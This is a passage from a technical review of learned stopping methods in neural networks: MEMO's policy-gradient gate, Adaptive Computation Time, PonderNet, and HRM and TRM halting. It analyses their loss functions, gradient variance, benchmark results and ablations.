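where π is the gate's probability and the expectation covers the reads that the network reaches. Training minimizes the loss, so the minus sign pushes π up. This shortens the runs if π is the probability of stopping and lengthens them if it is the probability of continuing.

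The paper uses π in two opposite senses. It describes an initial setting that brings π close to 1, "i.e. do one more hop", which makes π the probability of continuing. Elsewhere it describes the gate's output as the probability of halting, and an appendix uses it as the halting unit for Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), an earlier method of learned stopping.

The three-step example from the first section, with stopping probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, shows the difference:

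| Meaning of π | Sum over the reads reached | What the sum measures | Effect of the minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing | 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2 | Expected reads after the first | More reads |
| Stopping | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 | Chance of stopping before the maximum | Fewer runs to the maximum |

The paper justifies the term by claiming that the gate's probabilities add up to the expected number of reads. This is true only if π is the probability of continuing, and the term then needs a plus sign. If π is the probability of stopping, the minus sign is right, but the term does not measure the number of reads. A network that always stopped one read before the maximum would already get the best possible score on this term.

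This may just be a notation error, since the number of reads did fall during training. But the discount alone could have caused the fall, so it doesn't prove that the team's code had the right sign.

### The variance of a yes-or-no choice

The DeepMind team acknowledges the usual objection to REINFORCE, that its variance can be prohibitively high, but argues that a yes-or-no stopping decision has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of stopping. This is at most 1/4, which they found low enough for training to succeed.

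But p(1 − p) is the variance of the choice itself, counting a stop as 1 and a continuation as 0. What matters for training is the variance of the gradient estimate, which also depends on the rewards. Yin and Zhou (2018), in *ARM*, derive it exactly for a single yes-or-no choice. If stopping earns a reward of r₁ and continuing earns r₀, the variance of the gradient in the gate's logit is

p(1 − p) × [(1 − p) r₁ + p r₀]².

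For the first gate in the three-step example, p is 0.2 and the rewards are 0 and 1. The formula gives 0.16 × 0.2² = 0.0064, as before. If both rewards were 10 points higher, the true gradient and the variance of the choice (0.16) would not change, but the variance of the estimate would be 16.6, about 2,600 times as large.

In fairness, MEMO's rewards lie between 0 and 1. The term in square brackets then can't exceed 1, so the limit of 1/4 does apply to the gradient estimate for a single decision. Yet even a small variance is a problem if the true gradient is much smaller. Suppose MEMO already has the right answer and would still have it after another read. With a discount of 0.9, stopping earns 1 and continuing earns 0.9, so the gate should learn to stop. The true gradient is p(1 − p) × 0.1, which gives:

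| Probability of stopping | Variance of the choice | True gradient | Standard deviation of one estimate | Runs needed for the noise to match the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 361 |
| 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.0105 | 0.320 | 930 |
| 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.00066 | 0.081 | 15,000 |

The last two rows correspond to initial settings the team tried, which made the untrained gate likely to continue. Learning gets harder as the variance of the choice, p(1 − p), falls, because the gradient shrinks faster than the noise.

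The variance of the gradient also depends on the number of decisions, because all the decisions in a run share the gate's weights, including a bias that shifts every logit. Suppose the reward is always 1 and the gate stops with probability 0.1 after each read, up to a maximum of 20 reads. Each decision adds 0.09 to the variance of the gradient with respect to that bias. The average run contains 8.6 decisions, so the total is 0.78, about three times the supposed limit.

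The variance grows even faster if the network receives a reward after every read. According to *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), when the reward is a sum of D terms, the variance can grow with the square of D.

Subtracting a baseline from the rewards would greatly reduce the noise. In the first row of the table, subtracting 0.95 from both rewards would remove it completely. MEMO's value function could supply the baseline, but the published loss does not subtract it. Kunes, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Estimation for Binary Latent Variables via Gradient Variance Clipping*, consider plain REINFORCE too noisy to be useful in many cases, but note that it has often worked well with additions of this kind. When Kuo and colleagues returned to REINFORCE for stopping in 2026, they subtracted a moving average of past results.

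Two of MEMO's designers, Andrea Banino and Charles Blundell, soon changed their position on REINFORCE. In their 2021 paper on PonderNet, Banino and colleagues objected to its high variance and need for large batches, citing MEMO as an example. The formulas support the claim about variance, but the batch sizes don't clearly support the other claim. MEMO trained on batches of 64 questions for two of its three tasks and 128 for the third, while PonderNet used batches of 128 throughout.

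However, training ran for two million updates on two of the tasks, which gives even very noisy estimates time to average out. This may be why the team found the variance acceptable in practice.

### The paired associative inference task

The team's main test comes from research on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports memory. Someone who sees a girl with a woman one day and the same girl with a man a few weeks later might infer that the two adults are connected, without ever having seen them together. Neuroscientists test this ability with a task called paired associative inference.

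In the network's version, the items are photographs from ImageNet. The simplest form uses sequences of three images, A, B and C. The memory stores the pairs A–B and B–C separately, and it holds 16 sequences, or 32 pairs. Each question presents a cue and two candidate images, and the network has to choose the candidate from the same sequence as the cue.

Half of the questions are direct, with the cue and the right answer together in one stored pair. The others are indirect. For example, the cue may be A, with C and the third image of another sequence as the candidates. Both candidates appear in the memory, so only the link through B identifies the right one. Longer sequences of four or five images require the network to join up to three or four pairs.

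The DeepMind team compared MEMO with three other networks. One was the end-to-end memory network, and another was the Universal Transformer, a looped transformer from 2018. The third was the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), a 2016 network that can write to its memory as well as read it. These are the accuracies on the hardest questions, which link the first image of a sequence to the last:

| Network | 3 images | 4 images | 5 images |
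|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end memory network | 61.01% | 48.66% | 45.13% |
| DNC | 96.85% | 51.56% | 62.61% |
| Universal Transformer | 85.60% | 44.16% | 47.93% |
| MEMO | 98.26% | 97.22% | 84.54% |

Guessing between the two candidates would be right half the time, so most of the other networks do no better than chance on the longer sequences. MEMO's figures are averages over its five best combinations of settings, while each of the others comes from a single best run. This favours the other networks, but MEMO's lead on the longer sequences is far too large for the difference to matter. The DNC's scores are less certain, because an appendix gives different figures, 58.63% and 48.79%, for the same two tests.

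On five images, MEMO answered direct questions correctly 95% to 99% of the time, questions that join two pairs about 87% of the time, and questions that join four pairs 84.5% of the time. Most of the drop occurs as soon as the network has to make any inference, so the length of the chain does not seem to be the cause of MEMO's lower score on this task.

PonderNet later scored 97.86% on the three-image test, close to MEMO's 98.26%. PonderNet's standard deviation was 3.78 points over three runs, compared with 0.67 over MEMO's five settings. The runs were too few, and chosen too differently, to establish which method is more stable, but they give no sign that MEMO's sampled gradients made its results erratic.

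### Three reads, or seven

On the three-image task, MEMO made many reads early in training and later settled on three. In one indirect question that the team traced, the first read went to the pair containing the cue. The second went mostly to the pair containing the right answer, with a little attention on the wrong candidate, and the third confirmed the choice. The first two reads had already found both necessary facts, but a third would be expected if the gate stops only once attention has settled.

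Another run of MEMO learned to make seven reads and was just as accurate. Its first two reads attended to the cue's pair, and the next three to the pair with the right answer. A simple rule that stopped the network as soon as its attention repeated would have stopped it after two reads, before it had retrieved the answer. The learned gate could avoid this mistake because it also received the number of reads so far.

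Training led to different depths in the two runs, and seven reads take more than twice as much computation as three. With equal accuracy, the discount and the penalty should have favoured three reads, but evidently this was not always enough.

The team compares MEMO's three reads with the 10 steps the DNC needed to reach similar accuracy. They tried the DNC with only 0, 5 and 10 extra steps, so six may have been enough. A DNC step is also a different operation from a MEMO read, and the DNC first has to take in the stored pairs one at a time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much computation the gate saved.

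It is also unclear how much MEMO adapted the number of reads to each question. Direct questions need one read and indirect ones need two, so an ideal gate would average 1.5 reads on an even mixture. The paper reports that MEMO converged to three reads, but it doesn't give separate results for the two kinds of question. The gate may have learned to stop after the third read every time, which would be easy because it has a count of the reads.

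### Shortest paths and bAbI

In a second test, the networks had to find the points along the shortest path between two points in a graph, with the links stored as facts. On graphs of 20 points with three outgoing links each, MEMO correctly predicted the first point on a three-link path 94.4% of the time, compared with 97% for the DNC. With five outgoing links per point, MEMO scored 69.2% and the DNC 30%.

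MEMO scored 68.8% on the second point in these denser graphs when it used its own answer for the first, and 85.4% when the team gave it the correct first point. The team credits MEMO's results to its ability to consider more paths as it makes more reads, but does not report how many reads it made.

The third test, bAbI, is a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short artificial stories. MEMO's best run had an average error of 0.21% and passed the usual threshold of 95% accuracy on all 20 tasks. The Universal Transformer had already passed all 20 with an average error of 0.29%. The choice of runs matters here, because MEMO's average error over its five best settings was 0.86%.

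### What the ablations tested

To find out which parts of MEMO were responsible for its accuracy, the team removed some of them and trained the network again. On indirect questions in the three-image task, the results were:

| Memory format | Without MEMO's attention mechanism | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Items combined, as in older networks | 57.6% | 52.8% |
| Items kept apart | 73.3% | 97.6% |

The new attention mechanism helped only when the memory stored items separately, and the network needed both to do well. Together, the two changes reduced the average error on bAbI from 14.8% to 0.21%. The team therefore credits both for MEMO's success at inference.

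None of these experiments tests the stopping gate. The team does not report the obvious control, which is the same network with three reads on every question. Extra reads alone were not enough for the end-to-end memory network, which did poorly on indirect questions even with 10, but its memory format may have been the reason. MEMO's high accuracy is therefore not evidence that learned stopping beats a fixed number of reads.

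Only one experiment varies the stopping method, comparing REINFORCE with ACT on the three-image task. The team attached ACT to MEMO and used the same gate network to make the comparison fairer. The REINFORCE version reached high accuracy after fewer training examples.

This is limited evidence in favour of the policy gradient, because the two versions also produce their answers differently. ACT averages the answers from all the reads, while REINFORCE uses only the last. The paper also doesn't give the value of ACT's time penalty, which strongly affects ACT's performance.

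## Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet: stopping without sampled rewards

MEMO's designers compared their policy gradient with Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), which trains a stopping gate by ordinary backpropagation. Graves, at DeepMind, introduced ACT in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), six months before ReasoNet. ACT does not sample when to stop, because Graves expected the noise from sampling to build up over a long series of decisions. PonderNet also avoids sampling during training, but corrects what its designers saw as ACT's faults.

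### How ACT stops

Graves's networks read a sequence one item at a time and can take several steps on each item. After each step, the gate outputs a halting value between 0 and 1. ACT adds up these values, and the network stops at the first step, N, where the total reaches 0.99.

The output is a weighted average of the outputs from all N steps. Each step before the last has its halting value as its weight. The last step gets the remainder, R, which brings the weights to exactly 1. Suppose the gate outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6:

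| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 (remainder) |

The network stops after step 3, but a fifth of its output comes from step 1. It averages its internal states in the same way before moving to the next item. Averaging states works only if the result is also a meaningful state. Graves argues that neural networks usually tolerate such mixing, and that training tends to concentrate the weight on one step.

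Backpropagation can adjust the halting values because they are weights in an average. If the output at step 1 leads to a larger error than the output at step 3, training lowers step 1's halting value, which moves weight to step 3.

### Why the penalty's gradient is biased

ACT needs a compute penalty because the network otherwise tends to run for as long as it can. Graves adds τ(N + R) to the training loss, where τ is the penalty weight, N is the number of steps and R is the remainder. N is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so he treats it as a constant, and the penalty's gradient comes only from R.

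In the example, N + R is 3.3. Raising the first halting value has this effect:

| First halting value | N | R | N + R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 | 0.30 | 3.30 |
| 0.48 | 3 | 0.02 | 3.02 |
| 0.49 | 2 | 0.51 | 2.51 |

Between 0.20 and 0.48 the penalty falls steadily, although the network still takes three steps. At 0.49 the network takes two steps instead of three and the penalty drops by about half a point, but the gradient does not include this drop. Over many inputs, such drops add up to a slope in the average penalty. ACT's gradient leaves this slope out, so averaging over more examples does not remove its bias.

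Banino and colleagues say the penalty's gradient passes only through the last step. More exactly, it passes through the last step's remainder, so it pushes every earlier halting value up by the same amount, τ, and has no effect on the last value. This could make a collapse to one step hard to reverse. If the first halting value reaches 0.99 on every input, the network always stops after one step, and that step has a weight of 1 however far above 0.99 the value is, so the gate's parameters receive no gradient.

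Graves also considered treating the halting values as true stopping probabilities and penalizing the expected number of steps, which is smooth. But the networks learned to keep this penalty low while still computing many steps. Suppose the gate outputs 0.98 at step 1, 0 at steps 2 to 9 and 0.9 at step 10. The expected number of steps is only about 1.2, although the network computes ten. Step 10 has a weight of 0.018, but the network can make that step's output vector large enough to dominate the average.

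### Sensitivity to the penalty weight

Prediction error and computing steps have no common unit, so a designer has to find the time penalty τ by trial and error. Graves calls the networks' behaviour "quite sensitive" to τ, and the best value varied between tasks.

In Graves's parity task, the network receives 64 numbers, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and must determine whether the number of 1s is odd. A network without ACT was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT, the average error was below 5% for penalties of 0.03 or less, and smaller penalties gave faster learning and better accuracy. In a task of adding numbers with up to five digits, networks learned a perfect solution with every penalty he tried, but those with larger penalties needed fewer training examples. The networks that used the fewest steps on the addition task took about one step per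 digit.

The extra steps helped less on other tasks. Sorting errors fell from about 12% to 6%, but this took roughly nine times the computation. Networks with and without ACT were about equally accurate at predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. The ACT networks took more steps at the spaces between words, but not on unpredictable strings such as ID numbers, where extra computation could not help.

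These comparisons mostly set ACT against a network that takes one step. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added the missing fixed-depth control. They counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy:

| Version | Parity, mean steps | Parity, updates to solve | Addition, mean steps | Addition, updates to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
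| ACT, τ = 0.1 | 1.00 | not solved | 1.01 | not solved |
| ACT, τ = 0.01 | 1.81 | 53,000 | 5.08 | 899,000 |
| ACT, τ = 0.005 | 2.03 | 356,000 | 6.74 | 988,000 |
| ACT, τ = 0.001 | 2.04 | 55,000 | 11.91 | not solved |
| Always two steps | 2 | 22,000 | 2 | not solved |
| Always three steps | 3 | 49,000 | 3 | 997,000 |
| Always five steps | 5 | 27,000 | 5 | 514,000 |

The fixed networks learned parity faster than any ACT network, and the network with five fixed steps learned addition fastest. Fojo and colleagues conclude that fixed repetition also solves the tasks in fewer steps than ACT. That holds for addition, but on parity one ACT network averaged 1.81 steps, compared with 2 for fixed repetition. A designer still has to choose the number of fixed steps, since two were too few for addition, but this number is easier to interpret than τ.

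ACT did better in the Universal Transformer, the looped transformer that MEMO was compared with. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) gave each word or fact in the input its own ACT gate. On the bAbI question-answering tasks, the version with ACT had an average error of 0.29%, against 0.47% with a fixed number of steps. The average number of steps rose from 2.3 on tasks that need one fact to 3.8 on tasks that need three.

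Dehghani and colleagues also tested ACT on LAMBADA, where the network has to predict the last word of a passage. With ACT, the network took 8.2 steps on average, so they trained fixed versions with six, eight and nine steps. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a network predicts the word, was 142 with ACT and 202 for the best fixed version. But accuracy was only 19% with ACT, against 18% for that version, so ACT apparently helped mainly by giving the right word more probability when it was not the first choice. They suggest that ACT acts as a regularizer, by encouraging fewer steps on some words and allowing more on others. On machine translation, ACT made results slightly worse.

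### PonderNet's loss and prior

PonderNet uses the kind of gate described in the first section, with stopping distribution pₖ, but makes random draws only when it answers. In training it runs many steps, computes the prediction error Lₖ at each, and minimizes

Σₖ pₖ Lₖ + β Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / πₖ).

The first sum is the average error over the stopping distribution, and it is a smooth function of the gate outputs. Because each step has its own error, the trick with large output vectors no longer works. If the network has a 98% chance of stopping at step 1, the error at step 1 gets 98% of the weight, however good the later answers are.

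The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the stopping distribution is from a chosen prior, πₖ. PonderNet uses a geometric prior, πₖ = λ(1 − λ)ᵏ⁻¹, which is the distribution a gate with a constant output λ would produce. Its average is 1/λ steps, so a designer who expects five steps sets λ to 0.2. The divergence also discourages the gate from giving any depth zero probability, so late answers still contribute to training.

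The prior only loosely controls the expected number of steps, because Banino and colleagues gave it a weight β of 0.01. For given errors, the distribution that minimizes the loss is proportional to πₖ exp(−Lₖ/β). If one step's error is 0.05 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's falls by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. The prior therefore matters mainly when several steps have almost the same error, and at the start of training, before the network has learned anything.

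### Averaging the errors or the probabilities

If qₖ is the probability of the right answer at step k and the error is −log qₖ, PonderNet minimizes the average of the log losses, Σₖ pₖ(−log qₖ), in its first term. ReasoNet's update, as derived earlier, minimizes the log loss of the average probability, −log(Σₖ pₖ qₖ), which is never larger than the average of the log losses.

The difference is greatest when the network might stop on a bad answer. Take stopping probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, with a right-answer probability of 0.9 at steps 2 and 3:

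| Probability of the right answer at step 1 | PonderNet's average loss | ReasoNet's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 1.47 | 0.33 |

PonderNet's loss nearly triples when the first answer becomes confidently wrong, while ReasoNet's hardly changes. ReasoNet's loss is closer to the goal of maximizing correct answers, since a stop at step 1 is almost certainly an error in either row. PonderNet's loss does more to improve weak answers. In the first row, it gives the answer at step 1 a training weight of 0.2, equal to the probability of stopping there, whereas ReasoNet's gives it 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03. However, neither loss gives much training to a step where the gate rarely stops.

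ACT computes one error from an averaged output, so it never directly trains the output of any single step. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, measured the effect in language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and at most eight steps per token (a word or part of one). They trained one group of models on an average of the internal states, much as ACT does. When these models had to predict from the last state alone, their error rose by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, which is most of the gap in error between the smallest and largest models in the study.

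Models trained with PonderNet's loss could predict from a single state without any such rise. But with β at 0.01, PonderNet's own value, they still ran more than six of the eight steps, even under a rule that stopped them very readily. They stopped after about three steps only when Wu and colleagues raised β to 0.1. When *RecurTrace* (2026) added ACT or PonderNet gates to a looped network whose other weights stayed frozen, the network instead stopped after one loop on every input, at all three penalty weights tested from 0.001 to 0.1. *RecurTrace* attributes this to the frozen network and does not treat it as evidence against training the whole network together.

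### Bias against variance

PonderNet computes the exact gradient of the average loss, with no sampling noise. ACT's gradient also has no sampling noise, but it isn't the gradient of the average loss. A sampled policy gradient is correct on average but noisy. In the first row of the table above, the slope of the average loss with respect to the first gate's logit is 0.35, and PonderNet computes that figure every time. A single sampled run without a baseline would give 1.84 one time in five and −0.02 otherwise.

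Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, had already proposed a probabilistic version of ACT with a geometric prior. They compared two ways of training it on a 32-layer image classifier that chose a depth separately for each position in the image. One used REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline, and the other used the concrete distribution, which makes the choices smooth but introduces some bias.

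When the network made a separate stopping decision for each of the 1,344 positions, REINFORCE's gradients had about 100 times the variance of the other method's, and its accuracy was much worse. When the researchers pooled the positions into 21 or 84 groups, the two methods gave comparable results. This is good evidence against using REINFORCE in networks that make hundreds of stopping decisions per input, but weaker evidence against using it in networks such as MEMO, which choose a single depth.

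The biased method also matched ACT's balance of accuracy and computation, so a small bias in the gradient evidently need not prevent good results. Its networks still worked under the simple rule of stopping as soon as the gate output passes 0.5. ACT's networks lost at least 5% of their accuracy under that rule, because they had learned to spread their weight over several steps.

### PonderNet on parity

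Banino and colleagues tested PonderNet on Graves's parity task with ten random starts. It was more accurate than ACT and took fewer steps. In their experiments, ACT solved the task at only a few of the 20 penalty weights they tried, and its results varied greatly between random starts. Graves had found average errors below 5% throughout that range. The later study used a different learning rate and a lower maximum depth, so part of ACT's instability may come from these differences in training.

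The more impressive result was on longer inputs. The team trained networks on vectors with 1 to 48 nonzero numbers and tested them on vectors with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate, and its average number of steps rose from about three to five, while ACT did no better than guessing. The team included no fixed-depth control, so it is uncertain whether the extra steps were necessary. Fojo and colleagues' network solved the ordinary version of the task with two steps on every input.

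PonderNet solved the task at every prior tested except λ = 0.9, which corresponds to an average of about one step. Even with that prior, solving the task by always stopping at step 3 would add a penalty of only 0.05, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing. That solution is probably hard to reach, though. Early in training, the answer at every step is a guess, so the prior determines where the network stops. It puts 90% of the probability on step 1 and less than 1% on step 3, so the later answers get hardly any training.

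With λ = 0.1, the prior average was 10 steps, but the trained networks took about three. Banino and colleagues present this as robustness to the prior, and attribute PonderNet's efficiency to "a form of Occam's razor". The prior can't have caused the reduction, because it favoured longer runs. If every answer from step 3 onwards had been equally good, the prior would have kept the average at around nine or ten steps. The later answers were probably slightly worse, and with such a small β, a slight difference is enough to outweigh the prior.

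### Question answering and inference

On bAbI, a transformer with PonderNet had an average error of 0.15%, compared with 0.29% for the Universal Transformer, and both passed all 20 tasks. PonderNet's figure is an average over five training runs with the best settings, while the Universal Transformer's uses the best of ten runs on each task. The Universal Transformer's average over all ten runs was 1.12%, so PonderNet's lead in accuracy may be larger than 0.14 percentage points.

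Banino and colleagues also report that PonderNet needed 1,658 steps to solve the tasks and the Universal Transformer needed 10,161, but they do not define these steps. They cannot be steps per question, because PonderNet's maximum was 10. The Universal Transformer sets a depth for every position in the input, while PonderNet sets one for the whole input, so the two totals may not count the same thing, and the sixfold difference is only weak evidence that PonderNet computes less.

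PonderNet nearly matched MEMO on the hardest questions of MEMO's three-image inference task, and scored 12 points higher than the Universal Transformer. Banino and colleagues describe PonderNet and the Universal Transformer as having the same architecture here, but they say in their appendix that they gave PonderNet an additional memory. Some of the gain could therefore come from this memory rather than from the way PonderNet learns to stop.

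### The price of an exact gradient

Like ReasoNet, PonderNet avoids sampling noise by running and supervising many steps for every training example, including steps it will rarely use after training. In the general method, the network keeps running on each training example until the probability of having stopped exceeds 95%. A gate that stopped with probability 0.1 after each step would take 10 steps on average when answering but 29 in training. Backpropagation also must keep the intermediate results of all those steps in memory.

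Producing an answer at every step can take more computation than the steps themselves. In the inference task, the network produces its answer at step k by applying an encoder layer k times and then a decoder layer k times. Supervising ten steps takes ten encoder passes, because each pass builds on the last, but 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 decoder passes. A single run that stopped at step 3 would need three of each.

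PonderNet's computation grows much faster when a network contains several parts that each choose their own depth. With three such parts and up to ten steps in each, PonderNet would have to compute the error for 1,000 combinations. ACT passes on one averaged output from each part, so it needs at most 30 steps. Banino and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of ACT. Sampling also becomes attractive in such cases, as it did for BlockDrop, which has billions of combinations.

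Sampling does not always reduce the computation needed for training, however. Kuo and colleagues supervise only one sampled step per example, but their network still runs all 20 steps in training to compute the full stopping distribution. An exact gradient does not guarantee consistent results either. In their tests on binary addition, networks trained with a PonderNet-style loss were less accurate than those trained with a policy gradient, and their results varied more between runs.

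## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: learning the value of stopping

The gates in MEMO and PonderNet output a probability of stopping. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network to estimate the values of stopping and continuing, and to take the better option. They used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method in which an action's value is the reward that should eventually follow from it.

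Their network, HRM, solves puzzles such as Sudokus and mazes. It uses latent reasoning, which means that its intermediate computation happens in hidden vectors instead of written words. HRM has only 27 million parameters, divided between two small transformers. In each round, one transformer updates its state several times, then the other updates once. A step, which Wang and colleagues call a segment, consists of a few rounds and ends with a complete answer. The next step starts from the states that the last one produced, and the limit is usually 16 steps.

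Training updates the weights after every step, using the error in that step's answer, without backpropagating into earlier steps. The error at every step that runs therefore counts in full, unlike in ReasoNet.

### Two values and their targets

After step m, a small output layer reads the slower state and produces two numbers between 0 and 1. Hₘ is the estimated value of halting, and Cₘ is the estimated value of continuing. Training moves them towards these targets:

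- halting: 1 if the current answer is completely right, and 0 otherwise
- continuing: the larger of Hₘ₊₁ and Cₘ₊₁, or Hₘ₊₁ alone at the maximum depth

The second target sets the value of continuing equal to the value of the better choice at the next step. HRM has to run one step ahead to calculate it.

HRM halts when H is larger than C, but in training it must first complete a minimum number of steps. This minimum is usually 1, but with a small probability ε the program draws it uniformly from 2 up to the maximum number of steps. These longer runs give the later answers some training even if the network currently tends to halt early.

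Like ReasoNet's reward, the targets include no penalty for extra computation. If a puzzle's answer is right and would stay right, halting and continuing are equally good, so small errors in the estimates determine the choice. Halting may have a slight advantage, because the halting estimate H is trained towards exactly 1, while the continuing estimate C is trained towards another estimate, which is always below 1.

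### A value compared with a stopping probability

Suppose HRM's answer is wrong after step 1 and right after step 2. After step 1, H is 0.5 and C is 0.4, so the network halts with a wrong answer. After step 2, H would be 0.7 and C would be 0.6. The targets at step 1 are therefore 0 for halting and 0.7 for continuing. The cross-entropy loss pushes each value's logit in proportion to the gap between the value and its target, here 0.5 downwards for halting and 0.3 upwards for continuing. This correction is the same every time, and it applies even when the network halts, because training also computes the next step's values.

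A plain policy gradient would train a stopping gate with an output of 0.5 differently. Half of the runs would stop at step 1, receive no reward and leave the gate unchanged. The other half would continue, and each one that ended with a right answer would push the gate's logit down by 0.5. If every continuing run ended with a right answer, the average push would be 0.25 in the right direction, although each individual run would give either 0 or 0.5.

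A halting value of 0.5 is an estimate that the answer has a 50% chance of being right, not a 50% chance of stopping.

The drawback, as with MEMO's value function, is that the 0.7 is itself an estimate. If HRM wrongly estimated the values after step 2 as 0.2 and 0.3, the target for continuing at step 1 would be only 0.3, and HRM would undervalue the second step until those estimates improved.

### Why the estimates stay stable

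Q-learning with neural networks is prone to instability, because the network trains towards estimates that change as it learns. To counter this, engineers often add a store of past experience for the network to relearn from and a slowly changing copy of the network to supply the targets, but HRM has neither.

Wang and colleagues attribute HRM's stability to its design and optimizer. They cite theoretical work showing that Q-learning can converge if the weights stay bounded, training includes weight decay, and the network normalizes its layers' outputs. HRM's transformers do this normalization, and its optimizer, AdamW, keeps each weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay.

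The task itself probably helps too. Training compares each answer with the known solution, so the halting target is not an estimate. The values also can't grow without limit, because they lie between 0 and 1.

### Adaptive and fixed steps on Sudoku

Wang and colleagues tested stopping on a set of 3.8 million training Sudokus by comparing HRM with a version that always ran the maximum number of steps. As they raised the maximum, HRM's average number of steps stayed low and fairly constant, and its accuracy stayed close to the fixed version's. Networks also improved when they ran for longer than in training. For example, one trained with at most 8 steps was more accurate with 16. Extra steps helped little on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

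HRM's released code uses the halting rule only in training, although these results suggest that the model saves computation when it answers new puzzles. Ge, Liao and Poggio pointed out the mismatch in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) and switched the rule on for testing. They tried one rule based on the halting value alone and another based on the difference between the two values, each with a range of thresholds. Neither was more accurate on Sudoku than running every step.

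Stopping could improve accuracy only if later steps turned right answers into wrong ones. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that on the difficult test puzzles, HRM kept a right answer once it had one. But on very easy puzzles, with only one row or one cell missing, HRM remained stable only about 75% of the time and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

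Early stopping might have protected those answers, but Ren and Liu solved the problem by adding a copy of each training puzzle with some of the missing digits filled in. This eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on the difficult ones from 55.0% to 59.9%.

They also found that HRM rarely approached a solution gradually. Its error typically stayed level for many steps and then fell to zero in a single step. This may make it hard to estimate the value of continuing, since a puzzle that is about to be solved can look much like one that never will be.

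### The ARC Prize ablation

In August 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, investigated HRM by removing or changing one part of the system at a time. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that replacing the two-part network with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by at most about 5 percentage points. Repeated refinement mattered much more. Raising the maximum number of refinement steps in training from one to two added 13 points, and raising it from one to eight doubled the score.

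The team also compared training with learned halting to training with a fixed 16 steps. Learned halting used fewer steps and improved results by a few points. Both versions ran the maximum number of steps when tested, so the comparison measures how halting affects training.

A further test measured the effects of refinement during training and at test time separately. A network trained with up to 16 steps but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one. Taking more steps at test time had a smaller effect. SAN had shown a similar pattern on reading comprehension.

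Rodrigues and Kang (2026) reached a compatible conclusion on Sudoku in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. Transformers that repeatedly refined a single state did about as well as HRM, while networks that did not refine their answers did much worse. On mazes, HRM's solution had largely settled after the first update, so a good stopping rule could save most of the steps there, even if it did not improve accuracy.

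### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has one two-layer network and 5 to 7 million parameters. TRM drops HRM's estimate of the value of continuing. It estimates only the probability that its current answer is completely right, and training moves on to another puzzle when this estimate passes 0.5. Computing a training target for the value of continuing required looking a step ahead, so dropping it reduces the forward passes per weight update from two to one.

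Jolicoeur-Martineau then reversed TRM's design choices one at a time and measured accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark with 1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| HRM's halting method, with two forward passes | 86.1% |
| Two separate networks instead of one | 82.4% |
| No averaging of the weights over the course of training | 79.9% |
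| Four layers instead of two, with fewer updates per step | 79.5% |
| Attention instead of a simpler way of mixing the cells | 74.7% |
| Far fewer updates within each step | 73.7% |
| Backpropagation through only the end of each step | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

The halting method made the smallest difference of any choice in the table, 1.3 points. That is no larger than the typical variation between training runs that Dillon (2026) measured for a similar version of TRM in *Speed is Confidence*. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that a related network performed about as well when it used only the halting value. There is therefore little evidence that estimating the value of continuing helps.

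Removing early stopping from training altogether was more harmful. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports a significant drop in accuracy on new puzzles but gives no figure, and suggests that the network spent too much time on the same examples. With early stopping, HRM averaged fewer than 2 steps per puzzle when training on Sudoku-Extreme, instead of 16.

The training details in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) show how much this matters. The training program processes 768 puzzles at a time, runs one step on each, and replaces any puzzle on which the network halts. Over 65,104 updates, it runs 50 million steps on individual puzzles. The network would work through about 3 million puzzles, counting repeats and altered copies, if it took 16 steps on each, and 25 million if it took two.

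This saving is possible without a learned output. The training program has the right answers, so it could replace each puzzle as soon as the network solved it. A learned output is necessary only for new puzzles, and on those TRM, like HRM, runs all 16 steps. Glass and colleagues also ran all 16 steps in their tests, and their copy of TRM reached 88.3% on Sudoku-Extreme.

Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues also disabled halting for their main tests when they retrained HRM, TRM and other networks under similar conditions in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026). They trained their own network with at most 16 steps on most tasks. Letting it run longer helped mainly on Sudoku and an arithmetic puzzle, and did little for mazes or ARC-AGI.

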